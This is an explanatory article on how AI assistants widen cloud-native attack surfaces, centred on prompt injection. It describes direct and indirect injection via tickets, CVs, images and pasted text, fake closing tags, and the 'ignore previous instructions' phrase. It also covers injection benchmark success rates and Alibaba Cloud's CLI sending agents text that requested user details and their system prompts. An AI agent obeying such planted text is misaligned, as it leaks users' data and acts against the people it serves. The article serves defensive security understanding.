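# How AI features widen the attack surface of cloud-native applications

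## Cloud-native applications, AI features and the meaning of attack surface

Developers build a cloud-native application as many small services that run in containers, usually under an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, which scales them automatically. An AI feature is any function that sends text or other input to a language model and uses the reply, such as a support assistant or a search box that answers questions about a company's documents. An application's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data in, take data out, or trigger its functions. An AI feature adds such points and changes what an attacker can do through some of the existing ones. How much it changes them depends largely on ordinary cloud configuration: which account the feature runs under, where its passwords are stored, and which other services accept its calls.

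### Containers, accounts and secrets

A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, so it runs the same way on a laptop and in a data centre. Containers on one machine share its operating system, which makes them lighter than virtual machines but also gives them what Kubernetes' *Overview* calls "relaxed isolation properties". Kubernetes, which Google released as open source in 2014, starts containers, replaces the ones that fail and spreads network traffic among the copies. The smallest unit it starts and stops is the pod, which holds one container or a few that run together.

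The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2024), the industry body that hosts Kubernetes, centres its definition of cloud native practice on "loosely coupled systems", which commonly use containers and microservices. Loose coupling affects security because an application's services communicate over a network, and each needs a way to decide which callers to trust.

AI features increasingly run in this environment. In the annual survey behind CNCF's *Kubernetes fuels AI growth organizational culture remains the decisive factor* (2026), 82% of container users ran Kubernetes in production, and 66% of AI adopters used it to scale inference (running a trained model). About 98% of the surveyed organisations had adopted cloud native technology, so the sample probably leans towards CNCF's own audience and the figures may be too high for industry as a whole.

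A program that calls another program needs its own account, known as a service identity. In Kubernetes, this is called a service account. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that every pod receives the credentials of a service account unless an administrator switches this off. A pod with no assigned account gets the default one, which can do almost nothing. An account gains further permissions, such as the right to read certain records, when an administrator binds a role to it. The credential is a bearer token, so anyone who presents it can act as the account. Since version 1.22, Kubernetes has given pods short-lived tokens that it replaces automatically. Older versions issued tokens that never expired, and administrators can still create those by hand.

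Other credentials, such as database passwords and keys for outside services, go into a secrets store. Kubernetes has one built in. According to Kubernetes' *Secrets*, it stores secrets unencrypted unless an administrator turns on encryption, and anyone allowed to create a pod in a namespace (a named partition of the cluster) can read every secret in that namespace.

The same documentation describes a way to protect a key by splitting a program into two containers. The front end deals with users, and the signer holds the key and answers simple requests from the front end. To use the key, an attacker then has to trick the front end into asking for something "rather arbitrary", which may be harder than getting it to read out a file. That reasoning suits a conventional front end, but one that contains a language model may well be easy to trick into making an odd request. The split still stops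 the attacker from copying the key, but it does much less to stop the attacker from using it.

Autoscaling matters mainly for cost. A controller described in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* checks load every 15 seconds by default and computes

desired pods = current pods × (current load ÷ target load), rounded up.

If four pods average 90% processor use against a target of 60%, the autoscaler increases the number of pods to six. The administrator sets the maximum number of pods. The formula is based only on load, so an attacker's traffic adds pods just as customers' traffic does.

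### One request through an AI feature

For example, an online shop that already runs this way, with separate services for its catalogue, orders and support tickets, might add an assistant. The assistant reads customers' messages, the shop's help pages and past tickets. It can look up orders and issue refunds, and it acts under a service identity. The shop pays an outside provider for the model by the token, the unit of text (often a short word or part of one) that a model reads and writes.

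A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message reaches a chat service, which is an ordinary web service running in a pod. The chat service checks the customer's login. Then, in a step called retrieval, it searches the help pages and old tickets for passages related to the message and keeps the best few.

Next the chat service assembles the context, everything the model receives for one reply. The context begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the customer normally doesn't see. Then come descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, the retrieved passages and the new message. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but they are tokens too, which makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions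 against the intent of the developer or user.

The shop sends the context to a model server, which loads a model and answers requests to it. The shop could run this server in its own cluster, but here the provider runs it, so the whole context leaves the shop's network on every call.

The model returns text, some of which may be a tool call, a request in an agreed format that names a function and its arguments, such as an order lookup for number 4417. The model has no connection to the order database, so the chat service carries out the call under its own service identity, adds the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. The model might then return another tool call, this time for a refund, and after that the reply to the customer, which the browser displays with any links and images the text contains.

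Each call in this loop resends the text from earlier calls, so a short message can produce a large bill. In an invented example, the system prompt and tool descriptions take 1,000 tokens, the retrieved passages 3,000 and the customer's message 40. The first call sends 4,040 tokens. The lookup request and the order record add 350, so the second call sends 4,390. The refund request and its confirmation add 110, so the third call sends 4,500. The shop pays for 12,930 tokens of input, before any discount for repeated text, to handle a 40-token message.

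The model is only one component in this chain. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, defines a language-model system as a set of software components that includes the model and may include user interfaces, databases and input and output processing. According to the review, these systems inherit the threats of common software and add new ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends the boundary to memory stores, monitoring components and the human operators. A wide boundary suits the shop because a fault in the search over old tickets can do as much harm as a fault in the model, and a review of the model alone would miss it.

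### Defining and measuring an attack surface

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *attack surface* as the points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to get in, change something or extract data. A point belongs to the surface even if an attempt there would fail.

The idea arose at Microsoft when Michael Howard, a security engineer, wanted to know whether the next version of a product would be more secure than the one on sale. Nobody he asked could say how to define the answer. In Microsoft's *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, he proposed counting the features open to attack, whether or not they had flaws. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, developed this into a count of "attack opportunities" meant to replace counts of bugs or vulnerability reports.

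*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) describes how Howard, Pincus and Wing made that first measurement. They listed twenty kinds of Windows feature that attackers often used, such as open sockets and guest accounts, weighted each by expert judgement, and added up the totals for seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 scored lowest, and Windows 2000 scored lower than Windows NT. Both results matched what engineers already believed, and the ranking fitted the versions' relative susceptibility to worms of the period. This is modest support for the method, since experts with the same beliefs had chosen the weights. When Manadhata and Wing tried the method on four versions of Linux, they found no systematic way to set weights, so they counted every kind of feature equally.

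Their own model avoids hand-picked lists. It describes a system by three kinds of resource:

- **Methods** are the pieces of code that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points). An entry point can be indirect. If a login page passes a password to a separate authentication module, the module is an entry point too, because an outsider's data reaches it.
- **Channels** are the means of connecting to the system, such as network sockets. The word is narrower here than in "exit channel", which covers any route by which data leaves, including a link or an image that a browser loads.
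- **Untrusted data items** are files, cookies, database records and other stored data that both the system and an attacker can get at. An attacker can write to a file today and wait for the system to read it tomorrow.

The attack surface is the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩ of these sets, relative to a given environment. System A has a larger attack surface than system B if each of A's three sets contains the corresponding set of B and at least one of them has an extra element. Manadhata and Wing prove that, all else being equal, the system with the larger surface is open to every potential attack on the other system and at least one more. Their proof is that an extra method allows at least one sequence of actions that includes it, which is impossible in the system without that method.

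The model counts any sequence of actions in which data crosses the system's boundary as a potential attack, including an ordinary customer's purchase. The theorem therefore guarantees only that there are more ways to interact with the system, some of which an attacker might abuse, and doesn't estimate how many are harmful. The comparison also works only between similar systems, such as two versions of one product, and it can't rank them when each has something the other lacks. For example, if a shop adds an assistant and closes its ticket form at the same time, the definition doesn't rank either version's attack surface as larger.

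Manadhata and Wing also weight the resources they count, because some are far more useful to an attacker than others. They compare each resource's damage potential with the effort an attacker must spend to use it. They estimate a method's damage potential from its privilege, since code that runs with administrator rights can do more harm than code that runs without them. For a channel they use the protocol, and for a data item they use the type, since a file can hold executable code while a Windows registry entry cannot. Effort depends on the access rights the attacker must first acquire.

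In a made-up example, the shop's refund function has a damage potential of 8. If only staff can reach it, an attacker needs a staff login, which might count as an effort of 8, so the ratio of damage potential to effort is 1. If any customer with an account can reach it through a chat window, the effort might fall to 2, which raises the ratio to 4 even though the refund code hasn't changed.

The metric deliberately leaves out several things that people often conflate when they talk about security. Manadhata and Wing define a vulnerability as an error that an attacker can exploit, and they stress that the size of an attack surface does not indicate how many vulnerabilities it contains. Suppose the shop's order lookup fails to check that the customer asking about an order is the one who placed it. The missing check is a vulnerability, but the lookup would belong to the attack surface even if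 the check were there. An exploit is the input or procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a script that asks about one order number after another. Risk combines the chance that somebody does this with the harm that would result, so it depends on who the attackers are and what they want. The model deliberately leaves out attackers' skill and resources. The extent of the damage is a separate matter that depends on what can be reached through the point of entry. A cap of 50 lookups an hour would make the theft much smaller without changing the attack surface or the vulnerability.

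Although the attack surface predicts little by itself, Manadhata and Wing argue that it is worth measuring because software ships with flaws its makers have not found, including kinds nobody has thought of yet. Developers can count the places where an attacker could reach such a flaw, even though they cannot count the flaws themselves. The argument seems at least as good for language models, whose failures are hard to list in advance, as it was for Windows.

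### The shop before and after

The table lists the shop's main entry points and exit channels, along with the refund function that an attacker might want to trigger.

| Point | Before the assistant | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entry: storefront and search box | Feed the catalogue and order services | No change |
| Entry: ticket form | Feeds a database that staff read | Also feeds the model, through retrieval |
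| Entry: help pages, which staff edit | Feed web pages for visitors | Also feed the model, through retrieval |
| Entry: delivery notes on orders | Feed the warehouse's screens | Also feed the model, through order lookups |
| Entry: chat box | Absent | Feeds the model directly |
| Entry: model output | Absent | Feeds the code that carries out tool calls |
| Function: refund | Staff trigger it | The assistant triggers it too |
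| Exit: web pages and order emails | Carry customers their own data | No change |
| Exit: chat reply | Absent | Carries the model's text, with links and images |
| Exit: calls to the model provider | Absent | Carry the whole context to another company, at a price per token |
| Exit: logs | Hold requests and errors | May hold entire conversations |

The most obvious way an AI feature widens the attack surface is by adding an entry point. Anyone with a customer account can type into the new chat box. Model output is also a new entry point, but developers overlook it more easily because it comes from a supplier the shop pays. It meets Manadhata and Wing's definition because the chat service receives text from outside and acts on it. If the shop removes nothing when it launches the assistant, the new surface contains the old one, and their theorem applies directly.

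AI features can also extend the reach of an old entry point. Even if the ticket form and database haven't changed, text that used to end on a staff member's screen can now be retrieved into the context of a later conversation. The model reads it there, and the model's output can trigger a refund. In the terms of the formal model, the refund function has become an indirect entry point for ticket text, because a chain of calls leads from one to the other. The weights change too. A scale that ranks data by whether it can carry executable code puts plain text, such as a ticket, near the bottom, but that ranking is out of date once a model reads the ticket and its output triggers functions.

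Older weaknesses can change in the same way. SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts database commands into an input field, is decades old and has well-known remedies. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* counts it as a language-model problem when a model writes the database query from a customer's ordinary sentence, or when untrusted text from the database ends up in the prompt. The shop's tickets are an example of the second case.

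Even before the assistant, a persuasive liar could use a ticket to get a refund from the staff who read tickets and approved refunds. But an employee handles one ticket at a time, may recognize a story they heard last week, and does not go back to an old ticket while helping a different customer. The assistant works on many conversations at once and can draw on the entire archive in each.

In the third kind of widening, an existing credential gains power, which requires no new code path for outsiders. Suppose the shop had an order-status page whose service account could only read orders. To save time, the developers run the assistant under the same account and add the right to issue refunds. The page now has that right too, though it doesn't need it. A bug in the page that would once have exposed delivery dates could now cost the shop money, and so could a copy of the account's token in an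 old log. Nobody reviewing the page's code would see a difference. Something similar has happened to real Google API keys that were created for other purposes and later gained access to language models.

Under Manadhata and Wing's definitions, two systems can have the same methods, channels and data items, yet one has a larger attack surface measurement if at least one of its resources contributes more and none contributes less. An inventory that lists only entry points would not show this difference. A team adding an AI feature therefore has reason to record what each service identity may do alongside the places where data comes in, and to give the assistant its own account.

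### What Kubernetes can and cannot check

Much of this widening happens above the level at which Kubernetes operates. A March 2026 CNCF post, written with two software companies, describes an engineer who runs Ollama, a model server, in a pod and connects it to a chat page. The chat works, the pods are healthy, the logs are clean and resource use is steady. Yet the engineer has put "a programmable system in front of your internal services", and possibly in front of credentials. Kubernetes schedules and isolates the workload correctly, but it cannot determine whether to let a prompt through, whether a reply gives away sensitive data, or which tools the model should be able to use.

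The shop assistant's pod calls the order service with a valid token and sends a correctly formatted request for a refund on order 4417. The network rules permit the connection, and the account has the right to make the request. Each of these checks works as designed. But whether this customer should get the refund depends on the conversation and on whether a sentence in someone's old ticket influenced it, and the cluster's controls cannot inspect any of that text.

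A sceptic could reply that Kubernetes cannot tell a fraudulent order from a real one in an ordinary web application either, and nobody treats that as a gap in Kubernetes. The post largely concedes this. It compares the situation to the security of ordinary programming interfaces, where the infrastructure handles routing and isolation while the application checks who is calling and what they have sent. Those checks are harder to do well when the application has AI features. A field for an order number can reject everything except digits, but a chat box has to accept a complaint in any words a customer might choose. The behaviour that follows is also probabilistic, so the same check may not give the same protection twice.

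Infrastructure controls still limit the damage. InfoQ's *CNCF Warns Kubernetes Alone Is Not Enough to Secure LLM Workloads*, a trade-press report on the post, describes access roles, network policies and container isolation as necessary but insufficient. An assistant whose account lacks permission to issue refunds cannot issue one, whatever text it reads. A network policy can also restrict the assistant's pod to the order service, the ticket search and the model provider.

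The post also recommends a gateway, a service between applications and models that routes requests and enforces rules on them, and organises its advice around a list of language-model risks from the security organisation OWASP. It says the provider of a managed AI service handles these controls for its users, which overstates the provider's role in a case like the shop's. A provider can filter prompts and limit request rates, but it does not know who placed order 4417 or what the shop's returns policy allows. The refund also runs in the shop's own cluster, under an account whose permissions the shop chose.

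## Prompt injection and why models do not separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the intent of its developer or user. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, someone without direct access to the model puts the text in content the model later reads, such as an email or a web page. The shop's assistant is vulnerable to both. A customer can type a message that gets the assistant to approve a refund the shop's policy forbids. Someone else can plant instructions in a support ticket, and retrieval may later add that ticket to a customer's conversation without the customer ever seeing it.

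Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. It means getting a model to produce something its maker trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. An attacker can combine the two, for example by planting a jailbreak in a web page. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against an injected refund request, because issuing refunds is part of the assistant's job. The request is wrong only because of where it came from.

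### Origins

In May 2022, Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, wondered whether services built on GPT-3 were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, and used the phrase "prompt injection". The software developer Simon Willison independently coined the same term that September and popularized it.

The early demonstrations were mostly pranks. A developer would prompt the model to translate the user's text into French, and the user would enter text telling the model to ignore that instruction and print a set phrase, which it did. The attacker was the user, so the likely victim was the company running the service.

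When applications began to fetch web pages and read mail for their users, the user could become the victim of prompt injection, and the attacker could be anyone able to get text into what the model read. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described this attack, called indirect injection, and demonstrated it against several systems, including GPT-4.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that it is dangerous to expect the same kind of fix for prompt injection as for SQL injection, which it is named after. David C wrote the piece after noticing that many security professionals with web experience made this assumption.

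Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. If the shop's order page builds a database command by pasting in whatever the customer typed, a customer can type a fragment of SQL instead of an order number and change what the command does. With a parameterised query, the order service first sends the database a command with a blank for the order number, and the database engine fixes the command's structure. The service sends the customer's text separately, as a value. The engine only compares that value with the stored order numbers, so it cannot treat the text as a command, whatever it contains.

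David C's argument that models lack an equivalent has three premises:

1. A model receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one.
2. Nothing in the model enforces which of those tokens may give instructions.
3. Parameterised queries work because the database engine does enforce that separation.

Prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. David C therefore places the vulnerability in the application's design, where developers join their own instructions to untrusted content in one prompt and then treat the reply as though the model had kept the two separate.

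The premise about databases is the least controversial, though the industry was slow to benefit from it. According to David C, SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave as developers add language models to most applications. The premises about models need more care, because researchers are trying several ways to build the missing boundary between instructions and data.

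#### Marking untrusted text

One approach is to keep instructions and data in a single sequence but label its parts. The chat service can wrap each retrieved ticket in tags and explain in the system prompt that tagged text is only information. David C cites Microsoft research that found that marking data in various ways makes injection harder, and adds that even plain XML tags can help.

An attacker might write a fake closing tag so that the rest of the ticket appears to be outside the marked passage. Developers can make the tags very hard to forge by choosing an unpredictable tag for each request, or by using reserved tokens that the software never produces from outside text. The model can still ignore the tags, however. A database engine has no way to turn a value into a command, but a language model uses the tokens inside and outside the tags in the same calculation of what comes next,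 so a persuasive sentence inside them can still change the output. Marking therefore gives the model better information about where text came from, but the first two premises still hold.

#### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models on conversations in which the system prompt, the user and a retrieved document conflict, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked source. This works well enough to cast doubt on one of David C's stronger claims, that a model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. A model that ignores 999 of 1,000 planted instructions has learned some distinction between the two.

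But a learned tendency is much weaker than enforcement. A programmer can read a database engine's code and work out that no value will ever run as a command. Nobody can check a trained model this way, because the tendency is spread over billions of numbers and no list exists of the inputs that make it fail.

A next-token predictor could in principle give a negligible probability to obeying any planted instruction, so token prediction alone doesn't rule out a full fix for prompt injection. The case against a full fix rests on the lack of a known way to build such a model or to verify that someone has. This is an empirical claim that could stop being true, so David C says only that there is a "good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate the problem.

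Another difficulty, which better training might not remove, is that an assistant is useful partly because it acts on what it reads. A user may tell it to follow the steps in an attached returns form, or to handle whatever a supplier's email asks for. The model then has to follow some instructions in the data and ignore others, depending on what the user would want. An order number never needs to change the structure of a database command, so a database can block this without losing anything useful. Preventing retrieved text from ever instructing the model would be safe, but it would also rule out much of what people buy assistants for.

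#### Detectors

A detector is a separate program that inspects text before the model acts on it. The crudest kind blocks known phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on this, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways. Trained classifiers handle paraphrase better, but they too estimate a probability from text, so an attacker can look for wording that scores as harmless. They can also mistake harmless text for an attack, such as a security consultant's CV that quotes a famous injection as part of a past project.

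*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), the main test of such defences, found that stronger attacks, adapted to the defence they targeted, got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

A detector still adds protection when an attacker has to beat both it and the model with the same text. David C advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of attacks, and treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that others can trick into using its privileges for them. The defences above, unlike limits on those privileges, depend on how the model reads text, so their effectiveness has to be measured.

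### Measured success rates

AI companies publish very different amounts about prompt injection. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compares four of them in 2026. Anthropic reported results from an outside benchmark, an outside attack tool and an internal browser test for its Claude Opus 4.8 model, while OpenAI reported an internal test of connectors for GPT-5.5. Meta, which releases models for others to run, had no comparable report on a closed model. Buyers can't compare these results directly, so tests that run the same attacks on several companies' models are especially useful.

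The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that it built with model developers, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, using attacks that people had submitted to public competitions. After removing duplicates, Gray Swan kept 1,804 attacks that carried over well from one model to another. They cover 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. Each attack is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment.

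Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report that accompanies the model, gives the results. An attacker succeeded against this model 0.1% of the time with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen tries, the success rate was 4.8% against the older Claude Opus 5. Among other companies' models, the rate was lowest against Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%, and between 24% and 53% against most. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their injection-specific safeguards. As Anthropic understands it, Gray Swan tested the other companies' models as the public gets them, so any extra protection would have favoured those models.

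These low rates show that training has achieved a lot, but they depend on the set of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had earlier reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark after fifteen tries, less than half the later figure for the same model. Between the two figures, Anthropic expanded its reporting to include nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks, which probably explains most of the rise, although some test settings also changed.

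Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so its system card also includes tests with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from experience which attacks work. Gray Swan trained the first version on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against newer ones. A second version trained for longer, on more varied attacks. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1, along with those from a browser test that Anthropic ran using attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7. "Safeguards" means detectors that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In the browser test, it also includes a classifier that can block the model's tool calls.

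| Test of Fable 5.1 | Scenarios | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeeded, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Tries that succeeded, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 40 | 200 | 9.26% | 31 | 2.05% | 18 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 40 | 200 | 56.87% | 38 | 12.80% | 36 |
| Operating a computer by its screen | 14 | 200 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.07% | 2 |
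| Browser | 110 | 10 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The attacks thus succeeded against the same model in about one try in a thousand on the fixed benchmark and in 56.87% of tries by the stronger coding attacker. Anthropic regards the coding tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who practises on the same scenarios used for scoring and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking. These are fair reasons not to treat 56.87% as a forecast, but they don't support the view that the model has a boundary between instructions and data, because a boundary like the database engine's would hold however much the attacker practised.

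The coding result also combines two models. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content flags a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger test this happened to about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, but the filter may have left it the milder attacks, so the zero probably overstates its resistance somewhat. The combined figure is the relevant one for anyone deploying the product, because the filter sent most of the requests to a model that is less resistant to prompt injection.

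The best evidence for optimism comes from browsers. The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection there, because no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in Anthropic's own software. In the later test of 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven with the safeguards off and none with them on, so the success seems to depend on the whole product more than on the model. Even with no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.7% of scenarios (at the usual 95% confidence level), if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of what attackers do. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

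Newer models don't always do better. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking injection. But in October 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported an improvement in the small Claude Haiku 5.5. The rates in the table are one version old, since Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

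### Why the number of tries matters

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each prompt injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100). If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts for the same odds.

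Repeated attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model, against which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some combinations of task and attack are much harder than others, and repeating a hard one adds little to the chance of success.

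The coding tests of Fable 5.1 show the same thing more clearly. With safeguards on, 2.05% of the first attacker's tries succeeded. If every try had had the same independent chance of success, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but only 18 broke. An average rate can therefore hide the difference between tasks that are nearly safe and tasks that fail often. A company that runs only one kind of task would need to know which group that task belongs to.

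An injected text that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on many others with similar settings. An attacker can look for such a text privately, on their own account, and then use it once on each target. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden instructions to forward a user's messages. The sender doesn't have to choose a victim, because the same email can go to a thousand inboxes and may compromise every assistant that summarises it.

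This weakens a defence that both Anthropic and David C give some weight to. Repeated attempts raise the chance of detection, and David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers will probably have to refine their attacks. That should work against someone who probes the shop's assistant a hundred times in an afternoon, but it works less well against an attacker who practises elsewhere or sends a single email to each of a thousand companies.

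### Cases at the edge of the definition

David C illustrates indirect injection with a CV. A recruiter's system prompts a model to score applicants, and one applicant has hidden a line in their CV instructing the model to approve it for interview. This fits the definition because the applicant has no direct access to the model and the recruiter wants an honest score. Hiding the line keeps it from human readers, but it would still be an injection in ordinary black type if the model obeyed it.

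A CV stuffed with false qualifications may raise the score just as much as one with an injected instruction, but the model is still doing what the recruiter wanted, with bad information. This kind of fraud worked on human recruiters too. The distinction is less clear than it seems, however, because text can borrow authority without giving a command. Kawada and Kellis found in 2026 that models trusted an answer more when the surrounding text attributed it to a tool. A note in a CV claiming that a background check had confirmed every detail would exploit that trust, and a detector looking for commands would probably miss it.

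Instructions can also reach a model through an image. A model that accepts images can read the words on a photographed sign, but the photograph contains no characters for a text filter to inspect. The software converts the image into numbers that join the same sequence as the rest of the input, so the mechanism is the same as for text and it makes sense to count such attacks as prompt injection. They matter most for agents that work from screenshots. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after fifteen tries was 4.1% for operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Those tasks also differ in other ways, so images may not fully explain the gap.

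Pasted text blurs the line between direct and indirect injection. Suppose an employee copies a paragraph from a web page into the chat box and asks for a summary, and the paragraph contains an attacker's instructions. This is indirect injection because the attacker wrote the instructions, but they arrive in the user's own message, which the model has learned to trust more than a web page. A defence that ranks text by the channel it came through will therefore trust them too much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also a greater tendency than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the weakness to text that staff paste in themselves, and Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, lists the handling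 of pasted text among the differences from Opus 5.

#### Alibaba Cloud's messages to visiting agents

In the hardest case, a cloud provider sent the injected text to its own customer. At the start of December 2026, a developer had an AI agent query storage, virtual machines, databases and billing through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some calls returned 7,153 bytes of English prose addressed to the agent instead of ordinary answers, according to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026).

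The message, supposedly from an "analysis proxy", instructed the agent to send back details of the user and the machine, including the login name, the email address used for code commits and the public IP address. It also requested the agent's model, task, operating instructions and list of tools. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that this amounts to the agent's system prompt. The message contained a threat to reject the request and a promise of a code that would unlock further requests.

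The developer supplied nothing, and there is no sign that any other agent did. To check whether someone had tampered with the connection, he repeated the requests with a separate program and found a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain. The message appeared only when a request carried the official tool's exact identifying string. He ran these tests on one machine, and another forum user couldn't reproduce the behaviour, but the company then confirmed that it had sent such prompts. It said that a high rate of calls had triggered them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning countermeasures as prompts. The Hacker News notes that this doesn't explain why a single request with the right identifying string brought the message back.

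Whether this was prompt injection depends on what "attacker" means. Alibaba Cloud owns the service, has a legitimate interest in stopping abuse and may refuse any request it likes. But it had no authority over the customer's agent, and the developer said that his queries needed none of the information. If an attacker is anyone who tries to turn a model against the intent of the people it works for, the message was an attempted injection whatever the company's motives. That definition seems better, because the agent would have been just as exposed if a criminal had written the text.

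An agent can't identify a malicious message by its form either. Ordinary error messages also contain instructions, such as to wait a minute and try again, and an agent that waits is doing what its user would want. This message differed in its purpose, which was to extract data that the task didn't require, and an agent can recognise that only by comparing the request with the task. The valid certificate proved only that the text came from Alibaba Cloud. A company such as the shop might well exempt its cloud provider's replies from inspection, on the reasonable ground that it already trusts the provider with its data. But once an agent reads those replies, instructions can also reach it through them.

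## What injected text can reach through tools and cloud permissions

A language model only produces text, so an injected instruction does damage when the application acts on that text with powers the attacker lacks. The shop's chat service, for example, can call the refund function, which customers can't call themselves. If an attacker's planted ticket enters a conversation, the model may return a tool call for a refund that the shop's policy forbids. The chat service then sends the request with a valid token, and the order service issues the refund.

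The chat service is the confused deputy here, since it uses its privileges for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The remedy is for the compiler to use the user's permissions whenever it opens a file that the user has named.

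David C argues that this vulnerability can be fixed in conventional programs but not in language models. The compiler's programmer knows which file name came from the user. In the shop's assistant, the system prompt, the customer's message and the old ticket all influence every tool call, and the call doesn't record which of them prompted it. He therefore puts the possible impact of an injection at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. That is an upper bound, since many injections fail, but the shop's developers can estimate it by asking what would happen if they published the refund function on the internet with no login.

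### Too many tools, too much permission, too little approval

The security organisation OWASP calls the general problem excessive agency. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines this as the vulnerability that lets unexpected or manipulated model output lead to damaging actions, whatever caused the output. A model that misreads an honest complaint and refunds the wrong order has the same excess power as one that obeys an attacker. OWASP traces the problem to excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy, and the shop could easily have all three.

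Its developers might give the assistant a tool that fetches any web address when it needs only the courier's tracking page. This is excessive functionality, and OWASP uses the same kind of tool as its example of something to leave out. The order lookup might have excessive permission, running under an account that can read every customer's orders although each conversation concerns one customer. The chat service might have excessive autonomy, paying refunds of any size without asking a member of staff. Each problem needs its own remedy, because removing the fetch tool would not restrict the lookup account, and restricting that account would not prevent a large, unjustified refund to the right customer.

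Permissions are the hardest of the three to judge by eye. A CNCF article on unapproved AI tools describes an agent whose only job is to restart Deployments, a type of Kubernetes workload. The article recommends giving it a role that can only get, list and patch Deployments in one namespace, rather than cluster-admin, which can do everything. According to the article, an attacker in full control of an agent with the narrower role still couldn't read secrets or delete workloads.

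The role is far better than cluster-admin, but it still lets the agent do more than restart a Deployment. Restarting a Deployment means patching it, and Kubernetes' access roles can't limit a patch to the field that triggers a restart. With the same permission, the agent can change which program the Deployment runs and which secrets its pods receive, or reduce the number of pods to zero. It could therefore reach the namespace's secrets without any permission that mentions them. To prevent this, an administrator needs either an admission policy, which checks each change before the cluster accepts it, or a small service that performs the restart and gives the agent no other action.

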